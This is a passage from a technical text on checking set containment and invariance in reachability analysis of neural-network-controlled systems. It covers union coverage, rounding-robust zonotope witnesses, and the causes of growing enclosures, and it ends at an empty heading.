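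Trying the largest sets first is also reasonable, since a set cannot fit inside one with a smaller volume. But a larger set may still have the wrong shape. A 2-by-2 square fits inside a 3-by-3 square but not inside a 10-by-1 rectangle, even though the rectangle has a larger area. If an earlier set lies inside a later one, as often happens while the enclosures are still growing, the tool can drop the smaller set from the comparison list.

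Comparing bounding boxes can rule out most of the remaining candidates. This filter never discards an earlier set that contains the new set by itself, but it can discard sets whose union contains the new set.

### Two boxes that cover a third

Let A = [0, 2] × [0, 2] and B = [1, 4] × [0, 2] be earlier enclosures, and let C = [0.5, 3] × [0.5, 1.5] be the new one. C sticks out of A on the right and out of B on the left. But the points of C with first coordinate at most 2 are in A, and the rest are in B. So C lies inside A ∪ B, but a tool that compares C with one box at a time won't detect this.

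Srivastava (1993), in *Subsumption and indexing in constraint query languages with linear arithmetic constraints*, met the same problem in databases. One example program starts with the intervals [0, 5] and [5, 10] and repeatedly adds the average of two stored intervals. The two original intervals together cover the first new one, [2.5, 7.5], but neither covers it alone. All the intervals have length 5, so none fits inside a different one, and a program that compared them one at a time would add new ones forever. If the program instead checks each new interval against the union of the stored ones, it stops after one round.

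Union checks need a weaker filter. The tool may discard an earlier set only if its bounding box does not intersect the box around X_k. Srivastava keeps the boxes in an R-tree, an index that groups nearby boxes under a larger one, so a single comparison can rule out a whole group.

### Why union coverage is hard even for boxes

Checking one box against another takes 2n comparisons in n dimensions. Checking a box against a union of boxes is coNP-hard, and the proof is short. It starts from logical formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is an "or" of terms, and each term is an "and" of variables and negated variables, for example

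p or (not p and q) or (not q).

Deciding whether a formula of this kind is true for all values of its variables is coNP-complete, a known result restated in *Complexity Results for Implication Bases of Convex Geometries* (2022).

Given a formula with variables p_1, …, p_n, let the inner set be the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Drop any term that contains both a variable and its negation, since it is never true. Turn each remaining term into a box whose i-th side is

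- [1/2, 1] if the term contains p_i,
- [0, 1/2] if the term contains "not p_i",
- [0, 1] if the term contains neither.

The boxes cover the cube exactly when the formula is always true. Suppose first that it is always true, and take any point x of the cube. Set p_i to true if x_i ≥ 1/2 and to false otherwise. Some term is true for these values, and x lies in that term's box.

Now suppose that some choice of values makes the formula false. Take the corner of the cube with x_i = 1 where p_i is true and x_i = 0 where it is false. Every term contains a variable or negated variable that is false, so every box is limited to x_i ≥ 1/2 for some i where the corner has x_i = 0, or to x_i ≤ 1/2 for some i where the corner has x_i = 1. The corner therefore lies outside every box.

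In the example, the boxes are the right half, the upper left quarter and the lower half of the unit square, and together they cover it. Without the term "not q", no box covers the corner (0, 0), and the formula is false when p and q are both false.

Srivastava gives a similar proof using half-spaces and at most three variables per term, so checking coverage is still hard when each box restricts only three coordinates. For H-polytopes in general, the problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a single uncovered point proves that the answer is "no".

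The check gets harder as the dimension n grows. N boxes have at most 2N different face positions along each axis, and these cut the space into at most (2N + 1)^n cells. In two or three dimensions, a tool can check every cell.

### Subtract one member at a time

For H-polytopes, the standard exact method removes the members of the union from the inner set one after another and looks at what is left. Let P be the inner set, and let a member Q have the inequalities a_iᵀx ≤ b_i, for i from 1 to q. The tool cuts the part of P outside Q into the pieces

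P_i = {x in P : a_jᵀx ≤ b_j for every j < i, and a_iᵀx ≥ b_i}.

The first inequality of Q that a point outside Q violates determines the point's piece. The tool uses one linear program to check whether any point of P_i strictly violates the i-th inequality, and keeps P_i only if one does. It then subtracts the remaining members of the union from each piece in the same way. If no pieces are left, the union covers P. If a piece is left after the tool has subtracted every member, that piece contains an uncovered point, and the tool can stop and return "no".

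In the two-box example, x_1 ≤ 2 is the only inequality of A that any point of C violates. Subtracting A from C leaves [2, 3] × [0.5, 1.5]. B contains that piece, so the answer is "yes".

Baotić (2009), in *Polytopic Computations in Constrained Optimal Control*, recommends first removing members that do not intersect P and inequalities that hold throughout P, since these inequalities cannot exclude any part of it.

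The order of the cuts also affects how many pieces are left. In *Model Checking Timed Automata with Priorities using DBM Subtraction*, David, Håkansson and colleagues subtract sets of clock readings in a similar way. In one of their examples, the same subtraction leaves four pieces in one order and three in another. They cut off a large piece first, using the face that reaches furthest into the remaining set, and choose again after every cut.

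With 20 members of eight inequalities each, there are at most about 27 million pieces in four dimensions, and usually far fewer in practice. Baotić points out that the pieces are cells cut out by only 160 flat boundaries, which keeps their number far below the 8^20, or about 10^18, that multiplying the choices would give. Baotić also cut cubes in 2 to 12 dimensions into as many as 500 polytopes and checked that the polytopes covered the cube. The running time grew roughly with the square of the number of polytopes.

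Baotić's algorithms assume full-dimensional sets and ignore leftover flat pieces. This is sound if P is full-dimensional and the members are closed, because a finite union of closed sets that covers the interior of P also covers its boundary. But if P itself is flat, for example because one state variable is constant, a tool that discards every flat piece would discard P and report it as covered, even if it isn't. The tool should first remove the constant variable, keeping only the slice of each member at that value.

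### Search for an uncovered point

An uncovered point violates at least one inequality of every member. Srivastava describes a direct search that picks one inequality from each member and uses a linear program to check whether some point of P violates all of them. The search may find such a point quickly, but proving that the union covers P requires checking every combination, which is about a billion for ten members with eight inequalities each. Srivastava expects subtraction to be faster when the union covers P and the direct search to be faster when it does not, and suggests alternating between them until one returns an answer.

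A mixed-integer solver can organise the same search better. Let a_ijᵀx ≤ b_ij be the i-th inequality of member j, and let δ_ij be 1 if the solver selects it for violation and 0 otherwise. A slightly simplified form of Baotić's program maximises λ over all x in P, subject to

a_ijᵀx ≥ b_ij + λ − M(1 − δ_ij) for all i and j,

δ_1j + δ_2j + … ≥ 1 for every member j.

M is a constant large enough that the first condition has no effect when δ_ij = 0. If the maximum is positive, x is an uncovered point. Otherwise the union covers P. The solver can stop early if it finds a solution with λ > 0, which proves "no", or an upper bound of at most 0, which proves "yes". If M is too small, it can exclude real uncovered points and lead to a wrong "yes".

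In Baotić's random tests, subtraction was always faster than the mixed-integer program. The mixed-integer solver found no answer within 24 hours for most of the divided cubes. That solver predates 2009, so the gap may well be smaller today.

### Split the inner set

Subtraction and the mixed-integer program both need the inequalities of the members, which zonotopes and star sets do not provide. A tool can instead split the inner set and compare each part with one member at a time, using any sound check for single sets. For example, a tool can cut C in the middle. The left half has first coordinates from 0.5 to 1.75 and fits inside A, and the right half has first coordinates from 1.75 to 3 and fits inside B.

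The tool splits a zonotope in two by halving one generator g and moving the centre by g/2 for one part and by −g/2 for the other. If a part doesn't fit inside any member, the tool splits it again, up to some limit. If it finds a point that lies in no member, such as the centre of a part, it returns "no".

This works well when the members overlap a lot, but it may never finish when they only touch. For example, suppose two triangles cover a unit square, one on each side of a diagonal. After d rounds of halving the square in both directions, there are 4^d small squares, and the 2^d along the diagonal still don't fit inside either triangle.

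The reachability toolbox JuliaReach combines several of these steps. According to its *Subset Check* documentation, the check for inclusion in a union first tries each member alone, then by default ignores members that do not intersect the inner set, and finally subtracts the remaining members from that set.

### Enclosures that consist of pieces

If the analysis splits the state space or the network's unstable neurons, each enclosure is already a union of pieces. X_k lies inside the earlier sets only if they cover every one of its pieces. But a piece that passes needs no further work, even if its neighbours fail. A tool can therefore keep a waiting list, which at first holds the pieces of X_0, and repeat these steps:

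1. Take a piece P from the list. If it touches the unsafe set, stop without an answer.
2. If the stored pieces cover P, drop it.
3. Otherwise store P, enclose its successors, and add the resulting pieces to the list.

When the list is empty, the stored pieces together contain all their successors, so by the earlier proof their union is invariant. *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019) describes this as the standard procedure for systems that switch between modes. In that procedure, only sets that fail the check start a new round of computation.

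If the stored pieces cover only part of P, the tool may propagate just the uncovered part, because it has already enclosed the successors of the covered part. A smaller set also usually gives a tighter enclosure. However, subtraction can leave many slivers, and it may be better to propagate a single box that contains them all.

Some tools also shorten the waiting list by comparing its pieces with each other. They may drop a piece only if it is covered by pieces they keep. Otherwise, a tool could drop two identical pieces because each covers the other, and it would never compute their successors.

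*Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) uses a similar shortcut for autonomous driving. It finds an invariant set for one part of the initial set, then checks only that the reach sets of the other parts enter it. It further splits any part whose reach set does not.

A common grid removes the hard coverage problem. Cai and colleagues divide the taxiing aircraft's state space into 128 by 128 cells, so they can check coverage by looking up cells in a list of 16,384. The same resolution in four dimensions would need about 268 million cells.

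In *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) keep an explicit list of pieces instead of combining them into one hybrid zonotope. They can then test each piece against an ellipsoid with a convex program, while a hybrid zonotope would need a mixed-integer program. Their input follows a fixed schedule, so all the pieces must lie in the ellipsoid at the same step, which a feedback loop without a clock would not require.

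### Why a convex hull needs its own check

Replacing the stored pieces with their convex hull after many splits gives a single set that is easier to compare with, but it can make the proof unsound. The hull also contains states between the pieces, and the tool has never computed their successors.

A small ReLU network can realise a one-dimensional loop whose map F is piecewise linear with F(−1) = 1, F(1) = 0 and F(0) = 10. From X_0 = {−1}, the exact sets are X_1 = {1}, X_2 = {0} and X_3 = {10}. The hull of X_0 and X_1 is [−1, 1], which contains X_2, so a tool that compared X_2 with this hull would stop at step 2, one step before the state jumps to 10. The correct test compares X_2 with the union of X_0 and X_1, which is {−1, 1}. The union does not contain X_2, so the run continues.

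To use the hull H soundly, the tool has to propagate H itself and check that the result lies inside H or the other stored sets. Here F maps [−1, 1] onto [0, 10], so the check fails. All of H must also avoid the unsafe set, including the parts between the pieces.

*Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* replaces each union with its hull during the iteration, so every later set accounts for the states the hull adds. In another analysis, it keeps finite collections of polyhedra and takes the hull only of the final sets. That final hull still contains every reachable state, so it can prove safety, but it may not be invariant.

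The toolbox in *JuliaReach* (2019) lets the user check containment before or after forming the hull. Checking before is more likely to succeed, since two pieces may fit into different earlier sets while their hull fits into neither, but it requires more comparisons.

The extra check is unnecessary if F is a single affine map on the whole hull, possibly with an added disturbance. The hull of an invariant union is then also invariant, because an affine map sends a point between two states to the corresponding point between their successors. This applies when the plant is linear and no neuron is unstable on the hull.

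## Make a passed check survive rounding errors

The matrix Γ proves containment only if HΓ equals G exactly. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and accept an equation once its two sides agree within a tolerance such as a millionth. An error of that size usually does little harm over 50 steps, but the containment argument relies on the same inclusion at every later step, without end, so a violation of any size invalidates it.

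Suppose a plant's next state equals its control input, and the network computes

N(x) = x + ReLU(x − 1) + 10⁻⁹.

From X_0 = [0, 1], the exact next set is [10⁻⁹, 1 + 10⁻⁹], which extends 10⁻⁹ beyond X_0. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would still report containment. But a state that starts at 1 exceeds 1 by 10⁻⁹ after one step and by 3 × 10⁻⁹ after two. The excess roughly doubles at every later step, so the state passes 10 at step 34.

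Solving the linear program in exact fractions would avoid rounding errors, but according to Hellwig and colleagues it is orders of magnitude slower. They run the solver in floating point and then check its answer exactly, under conditions that allow for the solver's errors.

### A witness with room for error

As before, the inner zonotope has centre c and generator matrix G, and the outer one has centre d and generator matrix H. Write ‖A‖∞ for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and (Γ, β) for the matrix Γ with β appended as a last column. Let H⁺ be any right inverse of H. The relaxed theorem states that the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one, exactly, if

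HH⁺ = I,

Hβ = c − d,

‖HΓ − G‖∞ ≤ ε,

‖(Γ, β)‖∞ ≤ 1 − ε‖H⁺‖∞.

The proof repairs Γ. Let R = G − HΓ be the solver's error, and let Γ′ = Γ + H⁺R. Then

HΓ′ = HΓ + HH⁺R = HΓ + R = G,

so Γ′ satisfies the original equation exactly. The repair adds at most ‖H⁺‖∞·‖R‖∞ ≤ ε‖H⁺‖∞ to any row sum, and the last condition reserved exactly that much room. The row sums of (Γ′, β) are therefore at most 1, which is the exact witness condition. Nobody has to compute Γ′, because it is enough that it exists.

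The error ε is a row sum, so if the inner zonotope has m generators and the solver guarantees each entry of HΓ to within τ, then ε is mτ.

The first two conditions still have to hold exactly. A right inverse exists only if the outer generators span the whole space. The tool can compute an exact one by picking n linearly independent columns of H, inverting that square block in fractions, and filling the remaining rows of H⁺ with zeros. The solver's β will usually miss its equation slightly too, but the tool can correct this by replacing β with β + H⁺(c − d − Hβ), computed in fractions. It must then use the new β in the row sums.

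The margin the theorem requires depends mainly on the shape of the outer set. With 50 inner generators and an error of 10⁻⁸ per entry, ε is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If ‖H⁺‖∞ is 100, the row sums may go up to 0.99995, so the margin is tiny. But if the outer zonotope has a half-width of only a millionth in some direction, ‖H⁺‖∞ is at least a million, and the limit drops to 0.5 or lower. When the thin direction is a coordinate axis, rescaling that coordinate before calling the solver helps.

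### Three squares that a rounded answer can confuse

The outer zonotope from the earlier example, with generators (1, 0) and (1, 1), contains a centred square if the square's half-width is at most 0.5. Here H⁺ is the ordinary inverse of H, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so ‖H⁺‖∞ = 2.

For a square of half-width h, the exact Γ has rows (h, −h) and (0, h). Suppose a crude solver rounds every entry of Γ to three decimals. For each of the squares below, HΓ then differs from G by 0.0002 in each row, so the limit on the row sums is 1 − 2 × 0.0002 = 0.9996.

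| Half-width | Does it fit? | Largest row sum of rounded Γ | Relaxed theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4902 | yes | 0.98 | proves containment |
| 0.4998 | yes | 1 | margin too small |
| 0.5002 | no | 1 | margin too small |

The solver returns the same Γ for the last two squares, although only one of them fits. A check that ignored errors below 0.001 would accept both. The relaxed theorem's check accepts neither, so it avoids the false containment but also misses the true one.

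In the middle case, a tool can often still prove containment by computing Γ′ in fractions and summing each row. The result is 0.9996 for the half-width 0.4998, which proves containment, and 1.0004 for 0.5002, which does not. For two ten-dimensional zonotopes with 50 generators each, the computation takes about 50,000 multiplications, which is fast even in exact arithmetic.

Minimising the largest row sum leaves the most room for errors. If that is still not enough, the tool can try the next enclosure.

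### From a numerical tool to a theorem prover

Hellwig and colleagues built the theorem into a longer pipeline around KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix programs with differential equations. KeYmaera X builds proofs from a small set of axioms, so a reader doesn't have to trust the numerical tool that proposed the sets. Its general arithmetic procedure is too slow for zonotopes with the usual 10 to 20 generators, so it needs the witness.

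An optimiser first searches for a large invariant zonotope. A MATLAB function then converts its centre and generators from floating-point numbers to fractions. The proof is about the zonotope defined by these fractions, so any containment that held for the floating-point version has to be shown again.

Next, KeYmaera X encloses the plant's motion over one sampling period in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that provably contains the error. Replacing the polynomial's nonlinear terms with further error bounds turns the Taylor model into a zonotope. One zonotope encloses the states at the end of the period, and another encloses the states throughout it. Together they are enough to check both of the earlier conditions for sampled plants.

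The method was tested on two small systems, both with a sampling period of 0.1. The first is a double integrator, a 1 kg mass pushed by a force of at most 1 newton. Its position must stay within 1 metre of zero and its velocity within 1 metre per second of zero. The second is a jet engine model whose two states, mass flow and pressure rise, must each stay between -0.2 and 0.2. The engine's proven error bound reaches about 0.029 in mass flow after one period, a seventh of the 0.2 limit.

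Neither example is a finished proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked containment by looking at plots of the sets, though they note that the relaxed theorem could supply a formal proof. In addition, the published Taylor model for the double integrator covers only the undisturbed system. Disturbances can change the velocity by up to 0.1t after t seconds, but the model's error bound is only 0.000001t and its polynomial has no disturbance term.

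A follow-up takes the machine checking further, for linear plants without a controller. In *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations*, Qian and Platzer (2026) took 100 zonotopes that JuliaReach had computed for a five-dimensional system, enlarged them by about 10⁻⁵ to cover rounding, and certified them in KeYmaera X. Each set must contain, with a positive margin, everything reachable from the previous one in a single time step. The invariance proof needs this step-by-step property.

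It covers only one unit of time, though, and none of this run's reach sets would fall inside an earlier one. One coordinate starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and decays steadily towards zero, so each set contains lower values of that coordinate than any set before it.

### Put a network inside the proof

Hellwig and colleagues prove safety for a control envelope, which is the set of inputs allowed in each state. Any controller that always picks an allowed input is safe. Neither of their examples has a neural controller.

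*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to connect a trained network to such an envelope. First, a person proves in KeYmaera X that the envelope is safe. The method then derives a formula that describes which control inputs the envelope allows. A network verifier checks that the network's output satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant set, so it doesn't have to follow the loop through time.

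Suppose a car is at position p > 0, and its controller picks a velocity v and holds it for up to T seconds. The envelope allows v if p + Tv > 0. The verifier has to show that the network's output satisfies this inequality for every p > 0.

The same step should work for the double integrator. Its envelope is a zonotope in three dimensions, two for the state and one for the force. With 20 generators, it has at most 380 faces, and the verifier would have to check one linear inequality per face on the state and the network's output.

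### The other places where rounding enters

An exact witness shows only that one stored set lies inside another. Each computation that produces those sets has to be rigorous too.

The network is the least obvious of these because rounding affects it twice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes errors in the verifier's arithmetic from errors in the network as it runs on real hardware. A verifier that computes in exact fractions removes only the errors in its arithmetic.

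Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a simple example of the second kind in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The researchers built networks that change their behaviour depending on the order or precision of the additions, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested.

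Rounding error is probably negligible for a normally trained controller, but a proof needs a bound on it. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no test image whose certificate rounding could make false at the usual perturbation sizes. But after Murray added large constants to one of them, chosen to cancel in exact arithmetic, a formally verified certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

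If the deployed network's output differs from the exact output by at most η for every state in the stored sets, the tool can treat the difference as a disturbance on the control input, which the invariance proof already allows. Murray's method computes such bounds for ReLU networks over a whole ball of inputs. The tool has to add η before it computes the next enclosure, because ε in the relaxed theorem covers only the solver's errors.

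The enclosure of the plant's motion must also account for rounding. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses the usual two-stage scheme to enclose this motion in Taylor models. The remainder in each Taylor model must cover both the terms the polynomial leaves out and the rounding errors in the coefficients it keeps.

Order reduction, which replaces a zonotope's generators with fewer, can lose states if a rounded sum is slightly too small. The tool can round those sums up. If the new set has n linearly independent generators, the tool can also run the parallelotope test in exact fractions to confirm that the new set contains the old one.

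Even saving a set to a file can break the proof. Writing [0, 1/3] with four decimals gives [0, 0.3333], which no longer contains 1/3. The tool should round outwards and continue the run from the rounded set, as it should with any enlarged set.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer should be able to recheck a closed run without trusting, or even having, the tool that produced it. The following items are enough to recheck the claim.

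| Published item | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| X_0, …, X_k in exact fractions | X_0 contains every initial state |
| How the tool computed each set, with evidence for the step | F(X_i) ⊆ X_{i+1} for every step in the chain |
| The indices k and j, or the list of sets that cover X_k | the outer sets belong to that chain |
| Γ, β, H⁺ and ε | the four conditions of the relaxed theorem |
| The enclosures T_0, …, T_{k−1} between samples | none of them intersects the unsafe set |
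| The network's weights and the model assumptions | they match the system that will run |

If X_k fits only inside a union, the reviewer needs a witness for each part of X_k and a proof that the parts together cover it.

The evidence for F(X_i) ⊆ X_{i+1} will probably take the most work, because it includes the network. If the tool cannot export a proof of its network bounds, the reviewer has to recompute them with a second verifier. Even Murray's certifier has a gap here, because a proof assistant has checked its theory but the program that runs is separate, unverified Python code.

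The model assumptions are easy to get wrong. They include the plant's equations, the disturbance bounds, the sampling period, the actuator limits, and the number format and order of operations in which the network runs. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a control envelope for highway driving is safe for all time, assuming among other things that the car reacts within a fixed time and can always brake with a certain minimum force. They published the proofs so that others can rerun them. But their model did not match the simulator used to train the networks, and even after trying to fix the inconsistencies, they found many states in which the networks acted unsafely.

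## When approximation error makes the sets grow

No containment check can pass if the enclosures keep growing. This can happen even when the loop's true reach sets shrink at every step, if the tool adds more error per step than the loop removes. Simulating a few thousand trajectories from X_0 shows whether this is the problem. If the trajectories spread out over time, the loop itself is expanding. If they draw together while the enclosures widen, the growth comes from the analysis, and a tighter analysis may let the check pass.

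### Why the growth factor has to be below 1

Suppose the enclosures are intervals [−a_k, a_k] with

a_{k+1} = g·a_k + d.

The growth factor g combines the loop's own contraction with all errors that scale with the size of the set. The constant d covers disturbances and errors of fixed size. X_{k+1} lies inside X_k exactly when g·a_k + d ≤ a_k, which means

(1 − g)·a_k ≥ d.

If d is positive, this requires g < 1 and a half-width of at least d/(1 − g). With d = 0.1, every interval of half-width 0.4 or more works when g = 0.75, but no interval works when g = 1.25. Comparing with older sets or with their union doesn't help, since each new interval extends beyond all earlier ones.

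For boxes in several dimensions, the half-widths form a vector h_k with h_{k+1} = M·h_k + d, where M has no negative entries. The largest eigenvalue of M then plays the role of g.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) gives a continuous-time version of this rule. It treats the lower and upper bounds of a box as the state of one larger system, called the embedding system. If the contraction rate c of that system is negative, the error due to the size of the initial set decays as e^(ct). Because c describes the computed bounds rather than the loop itself, it can be positive even when the loop is contracting.

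The growth factor may also depend on the size of the set. Tools often replace a nonlinear plant with a linear one around the centre of each set and add the linearisation error, which for a smooth plant grows roughly with the square of the set's width. If the half-width follows a_{k+1} = 0.8a_k + 0.1a_k², intervals with half-width below 2 shrink, while larger ones grow at an increasing rate. The check may therefore fail on a large initial set but succeed on each piece when that set is split into smaller ones.

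### Boxes around a rotating set

The earlier loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8 closes at step 2 when the tool stores exact sets. If the tool instead encloses every set in an axis-aligned box, the box grows at every step. A square of half-width a becomes a diamond whose corners are 0.8√2·a ≈ 1.131a from the centre, so the box around it has half-width 1.131a. At the next step the tool rotates this box, including corners that the loop never reaches, and has to enlarge it again. This growth is called the wrapping effect. From a half-width of 1, the box reaches 3.44 after ten steps, while the true set is a square of half-width 0.107.

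Boxes of other proportions don't help, because the largest eigenvalue of M is above 1. For a linear loop, M is the loop's matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. All four entries here are 0.566, which gives a largest eigenvalue of 1.131. In n dimensions, a rotation can widen a box by a factor of up to √n at every step, so in 16 dimensions a loop might have to shrink its sets to less than a quarter of their size per step before a box could fall inside an earlier one.

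Wrapping is easy to recognise when the plant is linear and no neuron is unstable, because only wrapping and order reduction can then make the sets grow. The growth factor is then the same for large and small sets. In other loops, the tool can bound two steps at once and compare the result with the box it gets by computing a box after each step. A large difference suggests wrapping, although bounding two steps at once may also reduce other errors.

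One repair is to turn the faces with the set. If the current set is {x : Cx ≤ d} and the next layer multiplies by an invertible matrix W, then Cx ≤ d is the same as CW⁻¹(Wx) ≤ d. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use the rows of CW⁻¹ as the next directions, with a pseudo-inverse if W has no inverse. In the rotating example, the faces turn by 45 degrees at each step, the sets gain no extra states, and the run closes at step 2 again. The new directions remove what Entesari and Fazlyab call shape mismatch error, but they don't reduce the error from relaxing the network.

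Using a fixed template with more faces is simpler. When Everett and colleagues increased the number of faces from 4 to 8 and then to 35, the sets became tighter each time, and the computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces. Zonotopes don't require choosing directions, because a linear map adds no error to them.

Analysing several steps at once also works. If a linear loop with matrix A contracts, the entries of Aᵐ tend to zero as m grows, so for some m even a plain box shrinks over m steps. In the example, m = 2 is enough, as it was with exact sets. The tool must still keep the intermediate sets and compare only those sets that the earlier rules allow.

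Multi-step bounds take longer to compute, because an m-step bound has to analyse m copies of the loop. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) reports finite-horizon results for three systems with two, three and six state variables. Bounding every step directly from the initial set took 29 seconds on the smallest system and failed on the other two. Alternating between one-step and multi-step bounds on a fixed schedule was fast, but the bounds were too loose to verify any of the systems. Rober and How's mixed method verified all three and took 32 seconds on the largest, a quadrotor.

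Grid methods avoid wrapping because they store values at fixed grid points instead of fitting a shape around a set. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares such a method with the verification tool NNV 2.0 on backward reachability, which computes the states that can lead to a given target. NNV's sets had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the grid method's sets, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension.

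### What relaxing the network adds

A zonotope tool replaces the output of an unstable neuron with a line plus an error interval. If the neuron's input z ranges over [−a, a], the enclosure is

ReLU(z) = z/2 + a/4 ± a/4.

For a general range from l to u, the error is ±u|l|/(2(u − l)). Among ranges of the same width, the error is largest when zero is at the midpoint.

Take a plant that doubles its state, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), and a network that computes u = −1.5x as −1.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(−x). The loop halves the state at each step. On [−a, a], each of the two neurons contributes an error of 1.5 × a/4 = 0.375a, so the tool gets

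u = −1.5x ± 0.75a and x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) ± 0.75a.

The new half-width is 0.5a + 0.75a = 1.25a. After ten steps the enclosure is 9.3 times as wide as at the start, while the true set has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original width. The two errors are actually always equal, at |x|/2 − a/4, so they cancel in u. The zonotope cannot represent this cancellation because it gives each neuron's error a separate generator.

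Splitting the interval at 0 removes the error. On [0, a], the first neuron returns x and the second returns 0, so the tool computes exactly [0, 0.5a]. On the other half, it computes [−0.5a, 0]. Both results lie inside the original interval, so the containment check succeeds after one step.

A tighter relaxation can be enough without any split. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower bounds, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, together with the upper line. The largest next state it allows is at x = 0, where the second neuron can be as high as a/2, giving 1.5 × a/2 = 0.75a. The growth factor is therefore 0.75, and this run also closes in one step. Star sets can store the triangle's constraints directly. Affine bounds give the same factor if the lower slope is α = 5/6 for both neurons, but α = 1 gives a factor of 1 and α = 0 gives 2.

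Hybrid zonotopes allow a compromise between encoding neurons exactly and relaxing them. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact sets grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons over all steps, so the method uses the triangle relaxation to keep it below a chosen limit.

To check whether relaxation is the cause, the tool can count the unstable neurons and repeat the run from a smaller set. If the loop settles at a state where no neuron switches, small enough sets around that state have no unstable neurons, so the relaxation error disappears. If neurons switch exactly at the settling point, as in this example, shrinking the initial set does not change the growth factor, and the tool needs a split or a tighter relaxation.

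### Controls paired with the wrong states

The two-stage scheme, which bounds the controls and then the next states, does much worse on the same loop. Even if the range of controls is exact, [−1.5a, 1.5a], adding it to 2x gives a half-width of 3.5a. If the plant multiplies the state by p and the controller adds q times the state, each step actually scales the set by |p + q|, but the scheme computes |p| + |q|. If the plant doesn't contract by itself, |p| is at least 1, so the computed factor can't drop below 1.

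A volume argument extends this to linear plants x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) in any dimension. The two-stage enclosure applies every control value that the network can produce on X_k to every state in X_k, so it contains a shifted copy of A·X_k for each value. Each copy has |det A| times the volume of X_k. If |det A| ≥ 1 and the control range contains values with different effects on the state, the volume grows at every step, so no enclosure fits inside a single earlier one, however precisely the tool bounds the network. Only a method that keeps some link between states and controls, for example by splitting the states, can avoid this growth.

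The double integrator, a mass pushed by a force, has |det A| = 1. Everett and colleagues analysed this system over five steps with a small ReLU network trained to imitate a conventional controller. They measured the excess area of each enclosure relative to the smallest box around sampled states, so an excess of 1 means the enclosure has twice the area of the box.

| How the tool analyses the loop | Excess area | Seconds |
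|---|---|---|
| Network and plant separately | 654,556 | 0.02 |
| Together, affine bounds | 1,590 | 0.02 |
| Together, affine bounds, 16 pieces | 34 | 0.26 |
| Together, semidefinite program | 207 | 43 |
| Together, semidefinite program, 16 pieces | 12 | 670 |

Analysing the loop as a whole reduced the excess by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time, so it is probably the first repair to try.

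Over several steps, the tool must also track how each state depends on the initial one. *POLAR* (2021) calls this the main challenge in computing reach sets for neural control loops. It stores each set as a Taylor model, whose polynomial part expresses the current state in terms of the initial state, but the remainder interval doesn't record this dependence. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), once the remainders grow large, the method behaves like plain interval arithmetic and errors build up rapidly. Shrink wrapping slows this buildup by replacing a Taylor model that has a large remainder with a new one that contains the original.

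If the sets still grow with near-exact bounds on the network's output, but shrink when the tool splits the state space into pieces, the likely cause is that the tool has lost the dependence between states and controls.

### Reducing the number of generators

Order reduction also adds error. It limits a zonotope's order, which is the number of generators per dimension. Girard's method, a common choice, encloses the surplus generators in a box, which reintroduces wrapping. With one generator per dimension, the method boxes the whole set at every step, and the rotating loop's reach set again grows by a factor of 1.131 per step.

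The damage depends on what the loop does next. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure the cost of boxing a generator g before a linear map M as

W(M, g) = sum of the entries of |M||g| − sum of the entries of |Mg|,

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. In the rotating loop, boxing the generator (1, 0) costs nothing, since it already lies along an axis. For (1, 1), the first sum is 2.26 and the second 1.13, so boxing doubles its contribution to the next set's width.

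The alternative is to absorb surplus generators by lengthening n independent ones that remain, much as Müller and colleagues lengthen their n chosen directions. If (1, 1) is among those n, absorbing another generator in that direction adds no error. For each surplus generator, RAZeR computes the error that each option would add, using the map the tool will apply next, and uses the option with the smaller error. With either option, the reduced set contains the old one.

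Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear benchmark scenarios with orders from 3 to 20. Its final sets were tighter than those of any single method on almost all of the scenarios, and it took about 10% longer than the best of those methods. Some runs with the older methods ended in what they call a set explosion. RAZeR did worse on two groups of benchmarks, and they attribute this to inaccurate predictions of the next map.

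*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) bounds the error of each reduction by the box around the generators selected for it, and carries that error forward through later steps. A tool that records this bound can show how much of the growth is due to reduction. A cruder test is to raise the limit on generators and repeat the run. Since containment checks are faster with fewer generators, the limit should be no higher than necessary.

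### Growth measured on a learned model

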